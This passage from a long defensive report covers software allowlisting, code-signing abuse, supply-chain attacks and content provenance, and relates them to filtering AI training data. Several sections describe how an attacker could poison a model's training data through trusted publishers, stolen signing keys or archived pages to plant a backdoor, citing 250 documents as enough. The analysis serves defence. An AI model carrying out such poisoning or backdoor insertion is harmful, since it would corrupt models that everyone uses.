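Old systems have been another obstacle. In 2025, 59% of the bodies told ASD that outdated technology had affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight, down from 71% in 2024. The main reasons they gave for keeping it were a lack of dedicated funding and of a workable replacement. These answers cover all eight measures together, so they don't show how much old systems held back application control. Old systems also explain the sudden fall in 2023–24 less well than the tighter standard does, because few organisations' computers would age enough in one year to cause it.

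The 48% is an imperfect measure of how well a mandate works, because it comes from a self-reported survey and only 101 of the 180 bodies that responded were required to reach Level 2. If the percentage applies to all 180, about 86 had reached it. Even if all 86 were required to, about 15 of the 101 would still have missed the target three years after it took effect. The number that missed it is probably higher, because some of the 86 will have adopted the measure voluntarily.

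ASD also applies default-deny to macros, the small programs inside Office documents. It wants an independent assessor to check each macro before someone signs it or puts it in a trusted location. Yet 81% of bodies reached Level 2 on macros. Few people need macros to do their jobs, so refusing nearly all of them probably causes little trouble, while refusing unknown programs affects many more people.

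ASD has said it will deliver its report for 2026 by the end of the year. The series may change after that. On 15 October 2026, ASD launched ASD Essentials, a successor to the Essential Eight, though it will maintain both during a transition period. According to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026), the new framework gives organisations more freedom in how they achieve each security outcome and rates different areas of their operations separately.

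### How Google shared the work among its staff

A Microsoft slide deck on the Essential Eight gives application allowlisting the top security rating, "essential", and rates its upfront cost as high and its maintenance cost as medium. At Google, maintenance was the bigger problem. A slide in *Santa Past, Present, And Future*, a 2024 talk by Markowsky and White, two engineers who had led work on Google's allowlisting software, describes maintaining allowlists as "not feasible at scale". The same slide states that most of the company's computers nevertheless ran in default-deny mode.

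The software, Santa, is a free program for Macs that checks each program before letting it start. Google combined it with a voting system called Upvote, so that employees could decide for themselves what to allow. Suh and Saltonstall (2021) explain in *Peer reviewed 'allow' and 'deny' software installation decisions to enable scalable protection* that Google did this because the more freedom a company gives its staff to install software, the more requests a central team has to review. They considered central review close to impossible at Google's size.

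Suppose a designer at Google downloads a small program for renaming files. Santa blocks it because it isn't on the list. Upvote shows her a report from VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and she votes to allow the program. Once enough colleagues have also voted for it to reach a "local" threshold, only the voters can run it. If the votes reach a much higher "global" threshold, everybody can.

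Any employee can also flag the program as malware, which suspends voting until an administrator reviews the file and either clears or bans it. One employee can therefore stop a program from spreading, although several must vote to allow it.

Suh and Saltonstall acknowledge that employees might approve malware by mistake. The voting thresholds limit the damage, because a program that hasn't reached the global threshold can infect only the computers of people who voted for it. They also argue that Upvote blocks attacks that install software without the user's knowledge, since a program that nobody asked for couldn't run until it received votes.

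To reduce the number of votes, Google let administrators approve a publisher's signing certificate, after which all software signed with it would run. It also let employees vote once for an application made up of many files, instead of voting on each file. New rules could take up to ten minutes to reach a Mac, and Google was introducing notifications to cut that to seconds.

Programmers were the hardest group to accommodate. Each time they compile code, they create a new program that no list could already contain. Google let administrators approve a compiler, the tool that turns code into a working program. Anything it produced could then run, but only on the machine that had compiled it. Staff who needed more than this could apply to leave default-deny. If their computers passed certain checks, Santa switched to blocking only known bad software. Suh and Saltonstall recommend allowing such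 exemptions only in exceptional cases.

Markowsky and White use an invented software company to show how much work each kind of rule takes. The company sells two programs and releases three versions of each. A list of hashes needs new entries with every release. Rules based on each program's signing identity need only two entries for all three versions. At version 3, the company changes its signing certificate, so a rule based on the old certificate stops working. A rule based on the company's Apple developer account (its Team ID) covers both programs in all three versions.

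Santa applies the most specific rule that fits, so an administrator can allow everything from a company's Team ID but block its cloud storage program. This avoids some of the trouble with publisher rules if the administrator knows which products to exclude.

### Figma's three-month rollout

Figma, which makes design software, later introduced Santa on all its laptops. sysdesign-wiki's *Rolling Out Santa Without Freezing Productivity*, a third-party summary of Figma's own account, gives much more detail about costs than Google has published. After a long period in monitoring mode, Figma took about three months to expand enforcement from the first 10% of laptops to all of them.

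Figma used that period to write the list. It logged every program that ran on its laptops and wrote rules for the most common ones first. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend using a clean computer instead, and malware already on Figma's laptops would have appeared in the logs. Starting with widely used programs from identifiable publishers reduces that risk, since malware on one or two machines would rank far below them.

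Figma ended up with about 150 rules covering programs for the whole company. By default, it approved individual programs by their signing identity. It approved whole publishers only after a stricter review, because a publisher-wide rule could allow too much. A rule that allowed everything from the software company LogMeIn, for example, would also have allowed its remote-access tool, which lets someone control a laptop from elsewhere. Figma also kept a denylist of about 50 rules, some of them for remote-access tools it had not approved.

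Those 150 rules did not cover free tools that engineers download from public collections such as Homebrew and GitHub. Many of these files carry no useful signature, so Figma had to list their hashes, which change with every new version. Staff wrote about 200 rules that each named a package, such as the text editor Vim. Every 30 minutes, an automated process fetched the current files from their official source and updated the hashes. This produced about 80,000 rules, roughly the number of viruses listed in the antivirus packages that Ranum complained about in 2005, but people made only about 200 of the decisions.

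A new laptop needed several minutes to download the long list, and the connection sometimes dropped partway through. Santa then blocked essential programs such as Chrome and Zoom on a new employee's first day. Figma fixed this by storing a short list of essential programs on each laptop.

Figma enforced the list first on the laptops where it would cause the least trouble:

1. The first 10% belonged to people who had run no unknown programs in the past month.
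2. The next groups, up to 70% of laptops, had each run fewer than ten. The security team investigated problems and added rules as it went. At this stage, new employees began to get laptops that were already in default-deny mode.
3. The last 30% belonged mostly to engineers and data scientists. Anaconda, a popular collection of tools for the Python programming language, signed its programs separately on each laptop, so the same program had a different hash on every machine. Rules loose enough to allow all of them would have weakened security across the company. Figma changed its server so that looser rules could apply to only the groups that needed them.
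4. At 98%, Figma paused for a month to deal with the laptops that still ran many unknown programs.

Until Figma's rollout reached 100%, anybody could type a command to return a laptop to monitoring mode while the security team investigated the problem. The team tracked how often people used the command to measure how much trouble the rollout was causing. Figma has since withdrawn the command, and laptops that don't comply now lose access to internal systems.

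In steady use, 19 out of 20 employees hit at most three or four blocks a week. When Santa blocks a program, the employee gets a message in Slack, the company's chat system. If automated malware checks find nothing wrong, the employee can approve the program, for that laptop only, and start it about three seconds later. Each approval creates a personal rule, and the typical employee has three. Staff resolve over 90% of blocks this way, without help from the security team. In a company of 1,000 people who each hit one block a week, that would still leave up to 100 cases a week for a specialist.

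The 90% figure measures convenience, not how many of the approvals were right. When a program isn't on the list, Figma relies on a malware scan and the judgement of an employee who wants to use it, so default-deny falls back on detection for the programs that nobody has approved in advance. As a further safeguard, if a program that an employee approved later gains permission to read the whole disk or control other programs, a separate system withdraws that permission until the security team has reviewed it.

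At Google, an employee needed colleagues to agree before a program was approved, which made mistakes less likely but meant a wait. Figma lets one employee approve a program if a scan finds no problems. Both companies could trust their staff with these decisions because a bad approval initially affected only the computers of the people who had made it.

### How many break-ins has it prevented?

There is little measured evidence that allowlisting reduces break-ins. The most specific figure comes from ICS-CERT, a US government team that responded to cyberattacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment in places such as power stations. It estimated that allowlisting would have mitigated 38% of the control system incidents reported in 2014 and 2015, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2016), a blog on chemical plant security.

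ICS-CERT estimated that allowlisting would not have helped with 62% of control-system incidents, even though control systems suit allowlisting because they often run the same few programs for years. It estimated what would have happened and did not compare plants with and without allowlists.

Other sources offer expert judgement without measurements. Sedgewick and colleagues write that allowlisting can stop most malware when properly set up, and can be much better than antivirus software at stopping unknown malware. But they don't report how many infections it prevents in practice. Google's and Figma's accounts don't compare infections before and after.

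Australia's figures can't show whether application control reduces incidents. ASD responded to 408 incidents that government bodies reported in 2024–25, compared with 406 the year before, while the share of bodies at Level 2 for application control rose by 12 percentage points. Those totals combine bodies with and without application control, and they depend on how many incidents each body chose to report. Only 35% of bodies reported at least half of theirs.

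A staged rollout like Figma's could provide better evidence, since for several weeks some laptops had default-deny and others didn't. But Figma started with people who ran no unknown programs, and they were probably already less likely to pick up malware. A company that chose the rollout order at random could compare the groups fairly, but it would need many laptops because serious infections are rare.

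### Programs and web pages

The cost figures are more useful to an AI developer than the security evidence because they show what makes an allowlist affordable. A company's laptops run a large but limited set of programs, and employees use the same ones every day. If a rule identifies Chrome by its signing identity, one decision covers every employee for years. Even a decision about one exact file can cover a thousand laptops.

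Web pages are different because developers remove duplicates before training, so most pages in the finished dataset appear only once, and a decision about one page is of no use for the next. Reviewing 100 million pages at five minutes each would take one person more than 4,000 years of full-time work. The crawl would also bring in new pages every day, much as Google's programmers kept writing programs that weren't on any list.

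A developer could approve whole websites instead, just as Figma approves some publishers. That would require far fewer decisions, but each approval would cover whatever the site published later, including its comment section. Santa lets specific rules override general ones, and the same approach would let a developer approve a newspaper's site but block its comment pages. Figma's automated hash rules are harder to copy, because few web pages have an official source to fetch hashes from.

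Letting people approve exceptions also works less well for data than for programs. When one Figma employee approves a bad program, the damage starts on one laptop, but a poisoned document that one reviewer approves goes into a model that everyone uses. Google's higher voting threshold for company-wide approval would be the better precedent, but few people would look at the same obscure page, let alone vote on it.

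Wrongly excluded data is harder to notice than a wrongly blocked program. An employee whose program won't start knows at once and can complain, and Figma could count blocks and fix the rules that caused them. When a developer's software excludes the gardener's article, the gardener doesn't find out, and the developer has no reason to look for it. The developer would have to search the rejected pages for good ones. This is easiest in monitoring mode, by running the rules over an old crawl and reading a random sample of the pages they would have rejected.

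## How do allowlists and signatures fail?

An allowlist excludes good items that lack proof and admits bad items that have it. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) found signed malware dating back to 2003. Attackers usually obtain a genuine credential or compromise somebody who already has one. They have rarely had to break the cryptography, though the makers of Flame, a spying program from 2012, did so by exploiting a weak hash function that Microsoft has since retired for certificates.

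### Valid certificates in the wrong hands

A certificate authority is supposed to check that an applicant is a real company or person before issuing a code-signing certificate. Windows then treats files signed with the matching key as coming from a verified developer.

In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues collected 3.2 million malicious Windows files carrying signatures and identified 43,286 certificates that attackers had misused. About 40% of the files had invalid signatures, often copied from other programs, and Windows normally warns users about those. But 23,252 of the certificates came from authorities that Windows trusts, so files signed with them triggered no warning. Most of those files were adware and other unwanted programs. The certificates used to sign outright malware came from 46 authorities.

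The team inferred how attackers got the certificates mainly from the reasons authorities gave for revoking them. "Key compromise" meant that somebody had stolen a company's key. If the authority had revoked a certificate because the holder was not entitled to it, the team looked the holder up in a database of registered companies. A match suggested a stolen identity, and no match suggested an invented one. The team then gave the same label to other certificates with the same name or key.

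| How the attacker got the certificate | Certificates | Malicious files signed |
|---|---|---|
| Stole a company's key | 284 | 21,991 |
| Applied in the name of a real company or person | 193 | 3,070 |
| Applied under an invented identity | 125 | 1,480 |
| Unknown | 22,650 | 1,887,730 |

Stolen keys are the largest known group, but the team could classify only 602 of the 23,252 certificates (2.6%), and the mix may be very different among the rest. The study also covers only signed files, so it can't show what share of all malware would get past a rule that required a valid signature.

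Malware signed with stolen keys was discovered an average of 66 days after signing, compared with 39 days for malware signed under invented identities and 25 days for malware signed under stolen ones. Stolen keys may take longer to discover because the rightful owner is still signing legitimate software with the same key.

Certificate authorities often check an applicant against company records in the applicant's country, and some countries' records are much less reliable than others'. Armenia ranked 85th among countries for certificates on legitimate software, but was in the top three for invented identities. An attacker who loses one certificate can also apply again under a slightly different name. Some attackers have swapped a capital I for a lowercase L, or replaced a space with another invisible character. Sectigo, a large authority, revoked two certificates that a malware author had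 used and then issued the same author 16 more, of which it eventually revoked seven.

Criminals can also pay others to sign their malware. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) disrupted a group it calls Fox Tempest, which had signed malware for other criminals through Microsoft's own signing service. The group had created more than a thousand certificates using hundreds of accounts. It used stolen identities to pass the identity checks, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Disrupts Malware-Signing Service Used by Ransomware Gangs*. In Zhao and colleagues' data, which ended in 2024, Microsoft had looked unusually good at preventing abuse.

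Others have attacked the authority itself. In April 2026, an attacker sent a malicious file, disguised as a customer's screenshot, to support staff at DigiCert, another large authority. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker then used the staff's access to collect "extended validation" certificates that real customers had ordered. These certificates require the strictest identity checks. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and linked 27 of them to the attacker.

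Suppose an AI developer accepts signed articles from any registered publishing company. A spammer could register a company, or apply in the name of a local newspaper that has closed, and then sign any number of articles. One certificate in the data from Zhao and colleagues had signed 2,089 pieces of malware, so one fraudulent publisher could easily supply the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor. A developer could telephone fifty approved publishers to check them, but not millions of small websites, so a large allowlist would depend on the same kind of outside identity checks that failed here.

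A developer's software also has to check that a signature is valid, not just that there is one. In 2017, Kim and colleagues copied signatures from legitimate programs onto known malware. The signatures didn't match the files, but 34 antivirus products were less likely to detect the malware afterwards.

### Revocation that comes late or never

An authority that learns of a misused certificate can revoke it. But authorities had revoked only 2,072 (17.56%) of the 11,797 trusted certificates that had signed malware, according to Zhao and colleagues. Zhao's team also ran Microsoft's checking tool, including its revocation check, on the 228,206 malware files signed with these certificates, and it accepted 91,346 (40%).

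The 2017 study found that 27 of 111 misused certificates (24%) had been revoked, but that sample is too small to show that revocation has got worse since. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) found that certificate authorities took an average of 171 days to revoke a compromised certificate after malware signed with it appeared.

Much of the delay in revoking compromised certificates comes from not knowing about the compromise. The 2018 study estimated that even a large antivirus company saw only about 36.5% of compromised certificates. In the 2017 study, eight software publishers confirmed that attackers had probably compromised their certificates, and five of them hadn't known. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that DigiCert revoked the stolen certificates within 24 hours of discovering them.

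The authority also has to choose the date from which a revocation applies. Suppose thieves copy a company's key in March and sign malware with it in April, and the theft is discovered in September. Revoking the certificate from September leaves time-stamped malware from April valid, while revoking it from the day of issue also invalidates all the legitimate software the company signed with that key. Zhao and colleagues found that authorities chose too late a date for 322 of 1,354 revoked certificates, which left 2,792 malicious files valid.

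Companies may also delay revocation to avoid disrupting their users. In May 2026, malware infected two OpenAI employees' computers and gave attackers access to code repositories that held the company's signing certificates. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) explains that revoking the Mac certificate at once could have stopped people from installing or opening the company's existing apps. OpenAI gave users about a month to update before it would revoke the certificate. It had found no misuse of the certificates and promised to revoke sooner if it did.

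Authorities can no longer revoke some certificates that have signed malware. To revoke a certificate, an authority adds it to a list and signs the list. Windows accepts the list only if the authority signs it with the key of the same intermediate certificate it used to issue the bad one. When an intermediate certificate expires, some authorities' rules require them to destroy its key. After that, nobody can sign a new list that Windows will accept, but the signatures on time-stamped malware stay valid. Zhao and colleagues call such certificates "ghost certificates". Of 9,725 unrevoked certificates that had signed malware, 3,789 (39%) met these conditions, and the number will grow as more intermediate certificates expire.

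Revocation would do even less for a trained model. It works on software because Windows can check a program again when somebody tries to run it. Deleting a document from the dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The developer can retrain without the document, which is very expensive for a large model, or train further on clean data and hope that the document's effect fades. In the poisoning experiments, it faded only in some cases.

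By the time anyone discredits a publisher, a model will probably have trained on its articles. Suppose a developer starts a training run every 180 days and discovers a bad source 171 days after its documents arrive. If the documents arrive on a random day, there is a 95% chance that a run has already used them. Holding all new data back for 90 days before training would reduce this to 45%, but every model's training data would then end three months earlier. The delay would also help only if somebody eventually found the bad source.

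### Trusted sources that turn bad

Checking who had released XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in most versions of Linux, would not have exposed its backdoor, because one of the project's own maintainers added it. Somebody using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the project for about two years, gained the right to publish new versions, and then added the backdoor. A programmer discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that remote logins to a computer were taking about half a second longer than usual.

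In 2026, attackers found much quicker ways in. They mainly targeted npm, a public registry where programmers share JavaScript packages. Many projects there now use an automated system, rather than a person's computer, to build and publish each new version. The system attaches a build attestation, a signed record of how it made the package.

On 11 May, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from the TanStack project within six minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker had proposed a harmless-looking code change the day before, which placed malicious files in temporary storage shared by the project's automated systems. When maintainers later approved unrelated changes, the release system loaded those files, and the malware used that system's permission to publish. According to VentureBeat,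 every malicious version carried a valid attestation. Within 48 hours, the campaign had spread to 172 packages.

Similar attacks followed. In June, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's account to publish malicious versions of at least 32 packages, which Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says had valid attestations. In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of another package, also with valid attestations. In September, an attacker took over a maintainer's account for 105 minutes and published malware the same way. The security company CloudSEK said of that case that "provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest" (quoted in Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*).

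The attestations in these cases accurately stated that the project's own system had built the packages. Outside researchers who looked at the TanStack packages noticed the malware in about 20 minutes, while TanStack's own monitoring gave no warning. TanStack acknowledged that the attack could have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some of the project's tests.

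Waiting a short time before installing new packages can be a good defence against fast attacks like these. OpenAI had been introducing a setting that refuses very new packages, but its two infected computers didn't have it yet. A one-day wait would have avoided the malicious TanStack versions and the one from September, which was the latest version for only 36 minutes. It would not have stopped Jia Tan's backdoor, which went unnoticed for weeks.

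An approved website can start publishing poisoned text in the same ways. Suppose a gardening magazine is on a developer's allowlist and its publishing software signs every article. Somebody who steals an editor's password can insert text into hundreds of old articles, and the software will sign the new versions. Or a freelancer might take money to include a particular phrase in everything they write. At one article every weekday, they would place 250 in about 50 weeks, less time than Jia Tan spent.

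Such an attack would be harder to notice than a malicious package. Malware has to do something, such as contact a server or copy passwords, and researchers constantly scan npm for this. A poisoned article does nothing until somebody trains a model on it, and no one scans gardening magazines for poisoned text. Poisoned data would therefore probably go unnoticed for much longer than the 20 minutes it took to discover the TanStack malware.

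The magazine could also start using a chatbot to write its articles. This is probably the most common of these failures, and it doesn't require an attack. The signature would still be valid and identify the right publisher, but a developer who approved the magazine for its human writing would get synthetic text.

A detector can help here, because the developer needs to judge only the publisher, not each article. If a chatbot writes a fifth of the magazine's articles and the detector catches 90% of those, it would flag about nine articles in a random sample of 50. The best detectors would almost certainly flag none in a sample of 50 human-written articles. The developer could repeat the test every few months and suspend publishers that fail.

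### Genuine credentials that prove less than people assume

The padlock that browsers have long shown beside a web address means that the connection is encrypted and that the site's certificate matches the address. Fraudsters can register a misspelt version of a bank's address and get a valid certificate for it, because they control that address. A receiving email server can likewise check that the domain in the sender's address authorised the message, but a fraudulent message passes this check if it comes from the fraudster's own domain or from a hacked account.

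On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera attach Content Credentials to photographs. Nikon said this would let users prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera. Eight days later, the company confirmed a problem that the photographer Adam Horshack had found.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how a user got a Nikon Z6 III to sign a picture that included a photograph from another camera. The Z6 III can combine several exposures into one picture, and it let him choose an existing file from the memory card as the first. He used a second Z6 III, without Content Credentials, to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" He then moved its memory card to the first camera and used that file in a multiple exposure. The first camera signed the result as its own photograph. heise online's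 *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out that he did not need to break the camera's cryptography.

Horshack then converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane into Nikon's file format, and the camera signed that too. Photographing a generated picture on a screen can leave visible traces of the screen, but this method made an exact digital copy, so it left none.

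Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued, but the signed pug picture still passed verification. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the available verification tools could check whether a certificate was still valid, but didn't by default. When Horshack turned that check on, his pictures failed. Photographers who already had a certificate could keep signing new pictures as long as they didn't connect their cameras to Nikon's online service.

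A developer who tried to keep out synthetic images by accepting any picture with a trusted camera signature would have admitted the pug. One precaution is to record exactly what each check established (for the pug, that a Z6 III signed the file) instead of marking the item "authentic". Someone who later learned of the flaw could then find every picture that depended on that camera's signature.

### Approved tools put to bad use

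An attacker may not need a malicious program to get past an allowlist if an approved program can carry out the attack. In November 2026, Rogue Authority's *A signed "photo" that installs Python* analysed a signed installer named like a phone picture. (Anthropic's model Claude writes the analyses on this malware blog.) Opening the file installed a genuine, signed copy of Python, a program that runs whatever instructions it is given, and attackers could then send it instructions over the internet.

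Rogue Authority's *Five layers deep* (2026) describes a fake advertising contract that was a renamed copy of Microsoft Word. When the victim opened it, Word loaded a malicious library (a file of extra program code) from the same folder. The library was signed with an extended validation certificate in the name of a Norwegian chiropractic practice.

Whether an allowlist blocks this depends on its rules. A rule that checks only programs would approve Word without checking the library. A rule that checks libraries but accepts any valid signature would approve both. A rule that accepts only libraries from named publishers would have blocked this one, since few companies have a reason to approve software from a chiropractor. Python is harder to control, because an organisation whose staff write their own scripts has to decide which ones Python may run.

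A website that publishes whatever its visitors type is the closest thing on a data allowlist to Python, which runs whatever script it is given. Some web archives can have a similar problem, because anyone can ask them to save a page. If a developer accepts every page with a copy in a trusted archive, an attacker can put up a page, ask the archive to save it, and then point to a genuine, accurately dated copy. To prevent this, the developer has to require an old copy, such as one from before 2022.

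### Do public logs, short-lived keys and second signers help?

One remedy that security engineers have proposed is to record certificates in public logs. Websites' certificates already go into such logs, so a bank can check whether anyone else has obtained one for its address. Zhao and colleagues describe code signing as much more closed, and recommend similar logs for it. With such a log, the chiropractors could have found the certificate in their name if they had checked.

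A log of certificates wouldn't reveal a stolen key, because the thief doesn't need a new certificate. Revealing one would take a log of every signature, which Sigstore provides. After the September attack on npm, Sigstore's log held the malicious package's attestation, which recorded the exact change the attacker made to the code. Such a record makes an attack easier to investigate, but it didn't stop anyone from installing the package.

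Keys that expire quickly limit the damage from theft, but they don't stop a fraudster who can pass the identity check again or an intruder inside the system that requests the keys. Somebody who steals a three-day key can sign malware for three days at most, compared with up to three years for some ordinary certificates. But Fox Tempest's certificates lasted only 72 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the group kept getting new ones. The fake phone picture carried a three-day certificate from the same Microsoft service, six months after Microsoft had disrupted the group. TanStack had also moved to short-lived credentials. Nobody stole its npm passwords or keys, but the attacker got the release system to issue new ones.

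The evidence for requiring approval from more than one party is better, though it comes from a single case. Apple checks Mac apps from outside its store and approves them separately from the developer's signature, a process it calls notarisation. When attackers reached OpenAI's certificates, OpenAI arranged for Apple to stop notarising new apps signed with the old certificate. Macs would then block a fake OpenAI app by default, even if its signature was valid, so OpenAI could wait a month before revoking the certificate. Nobody is known to have tried to use the stolen material, so the defence went untested.

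TanStack had seven maintainers, and devtake notes that an attacker could have published with any one of their logins. Requiring a second approval could reduce this risk. Suppose each login has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets at least one is 13%, and the chance of getting at least two is 0.8%, so requiring two approvals would cut the risk by a factor of about 16.

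The benefit of requiring a second approval depends on the logins being independent, and malware that spreads among colleagues could steal several at once. The TanStack attacker didn't need a maintainer's login, because the malware entered after people had approved the code. To stop that attack, a second approval would have had to come after the build, from somebody outside the release system. GitHub, which owns npm, has announced plans for a review period before new package versions become public.

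For data, a second signature from the gardening magazine's own office would add little to the first, since one intruder could probably obtain both. Requiring both the magazine's signature and a matching old copy in an independent archive would be much stronger, because an intruder at the magazine today couldn't change what the archive saved years ago. New articles have no old copy, so the developer would need a second person to read each one. That reader could catch a crude advertisement or a page of gibberish, but would have no reason to reject one more sincere-sounding recommendation for a pair of running shoes.

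## Who has adopted data provenance, and why?

Provenance records are most common where software adds them automatically or where recipients reject items without them. Elsewhere, only a small minority of items carry a record, and few people check the records that exist. Laws in Europe, California and China have begun to change this, but mainly by requiring AI companies to mark synthetic content, which does little to help a developer who wants proof that a person made something.

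### Content Credentials in cameras, phones and AI products

Leica sold the first consumer camera with Content Credentials, the M11-P, in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Adobe has since built them into its Creative Cloud editing programs, and makers of image generators attach them to their output. Phones will matter more than Leicas because people take far more pictures with them. Google said in September 2025 that its Pixel 10 phones would support the C2PA standard, Goldman reported in *Big Tech's C2PA content credentials standard for fighting deepfakes* (2025). The standard's other backers include Adobe, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

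Provenance records have many backers, but that doesn't mean many pictures carry them. Uravation, a Japanese company, analysed 31,734 images that people had checked with its AI-image detector. Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026) reports that 5.8% carried C2PA data and 87.3% had no record of AI generation, capture or editing. People probably submit pictures they already suspect, so the share with C2PA data could be quite different among ordinary pictures online.

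Uravation's count also shows that a record can reveal AI use that an image's appearance does not. Among the images whose records mentioned generative AI, the tool rated only 39.9% as likely to be AI-made based on appearance. Some of the rest may be real photographs with small AI edits, but a developer who relied on appearance alone would have let most of the images in this group through.

### What happens when people upload them

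Most pictures and videos reach the public through social media, where provenance records tend to disappear. In *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a clip with OpenAI's video generator Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to see.

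Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test at about the same time. It published 516 posts containing AI images or videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new items. According to *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

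Whether an item was labelled depended largely on which company's tool had made it. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Meta didn't seem to be adding Content Credentials to images from its own meta.ai site, although it sits on the standard's steering committee. Users can also lose the record by accident. Indicator found that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many platforms look for.

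A label is less useful to an AI developer than the signed provenance record behind it, because a crawler that copies an image may not copy its label, and neither the label nor the crawler preserves the signature. Platforms are better placed to use the record. An Adobe executive told Indicator that many of them read C2PA data on upload and sometimes use it only internally. Google and Meta both run large platforms and train AI models, so they could sort uploads by origin before removing the C2PA data that their rivals would need.

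Nearly all of this labelling concerns synthetic content. One exception is YouTube's "Captured with a camera" label. PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) reported that the label first appeared in October 2024, on a video from Truepic, a company that sells authentication tools. PetaPixel noted that getting the label required a careful workflow. A videographer has to keep the record intact through every step of editing, whereas AI companies can add their records automatically to every file they generate.

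### Signed software, models and datasets

Software registries have better adoption figures. npm introduced build attestations in 2023, and PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, did so in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). How common attestations are depends heavily on what one counts. Trail of Bits, the security company that helped PyPI build the feature, looked at the most popular packages about two weeks after PyPI's recommended publishing tool began adding attestations by default (*Attestations*, 2024). PyPI (2025) counted a year of uploads. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues checked the latest release of each package on npm, PyPI and the Rust and Ruby registries (*Reproducibility is Not Enough*, 2026). Santos-Grueiro sampled only packages with at least four releases since April 2024 (*A Difference Without a Distinction*, 2026).

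| Source | What it counted | Share with an attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 360 most-downloaded PyPI packages, November 2024 | 5% |
| PyPI | Uploads to PyPI in 2025 | 17% |
| Solarin and colleagues | Packages on four registries, 2026 | 2.0–6.6%, depending on the registry |
| Santos-Grueiro | Popular npm packages with regular releases, 2026 | 51.4% |
| Santos-Grueiro | Random npm packages with regular releases, 2026 | 25.9% |

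The lowest figures probably include many packages that nobody has updated since attestations became available. That matters for a developer who wants to authenticate web pages, because most pages are also old and their authors won't sign them now.

PyPI reached 17% largely because its recommended setup produces attestations by default. Anyone who already used the recommended tool and publishing method got them without extra work, which covered about 20,000 packages at the start. The designers had required this because earlier signing schemes left programmers to manage their own keys.

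Careful projects are also more likely to have attestations, so it is easy to overestimate the effect of the attestations themselves. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild published packages from their source code and compare the results with what users download. On npm, the share that passed was 24.5 percentage points higher among packages with attestations than among those without, even when the rebuilding software ignored the attestations. Letting the software read them added another 1.5 points. The first publishers to sign their articles would probably be careful ones too, so early results from a signed-only dataset could overstate the benefit of signing.

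For AI models, adoption seems to depend on the publisher. NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). But *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes signing a whole release as rare on open model-sharing sites. People may sign the model's weights but not the accompanying templates and settings files, which an attacker can then change.

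Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of signed datasets. The nearest evidence comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of public training datasets. Its 2023 audit, by Longpre and colleagues, covered more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of them, and the licences they listed were wrong more than half the time. A second audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech & Video* (2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, yet over 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restricted commercial use.

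These audits examined documentation rather than signatures, but they show how easily information about a source gets lost when someone turns that source into a dataset. If a curator has recorded the wrong source or licence, signing the dataset proves only that the error came from the curator.

### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose it costs a gardening magazine $2,000 a year to sign its articles, and each AI developer that insists on signatures would pay the magazine an extra $500 a year for signed articles. The magazine needs four such developers to break even. But if only one publisher in twenty signs, a developer that insists on signatures has to give up the other 95%. So the magazine and the developers wait for each other to go first, even if both would be better off with signatures.

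Something similar has happened with the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of all the components in a program. The supplier has to produce it, but it mainly helps customers, who can check whether they are running a component with a known flaw. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (O'Donoghue, Hastings and colleagues, 2025) reviews 40 studies of SBOMs. One article it discusses reports that only 18% of 412 organisations used SBOMs throughout the organisation, despite US rules requiring them for federal purchases. The article's list of obstacles includes the time needed to maintain an SBOM, the risk of revealing trade secrets and, more surprisingly, an unclear return for the customers who receive one.

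Other surveys in the review give higher figures, including one in which 90% of organisations had started on SBOMs or planned to. But a purchasing rule can make suppliers produce SBOMs without giving anyone a reason to read them. In another survey, only 31 of 138 practitioners used SBOMs they received, and 20 of those 31 did so every week.

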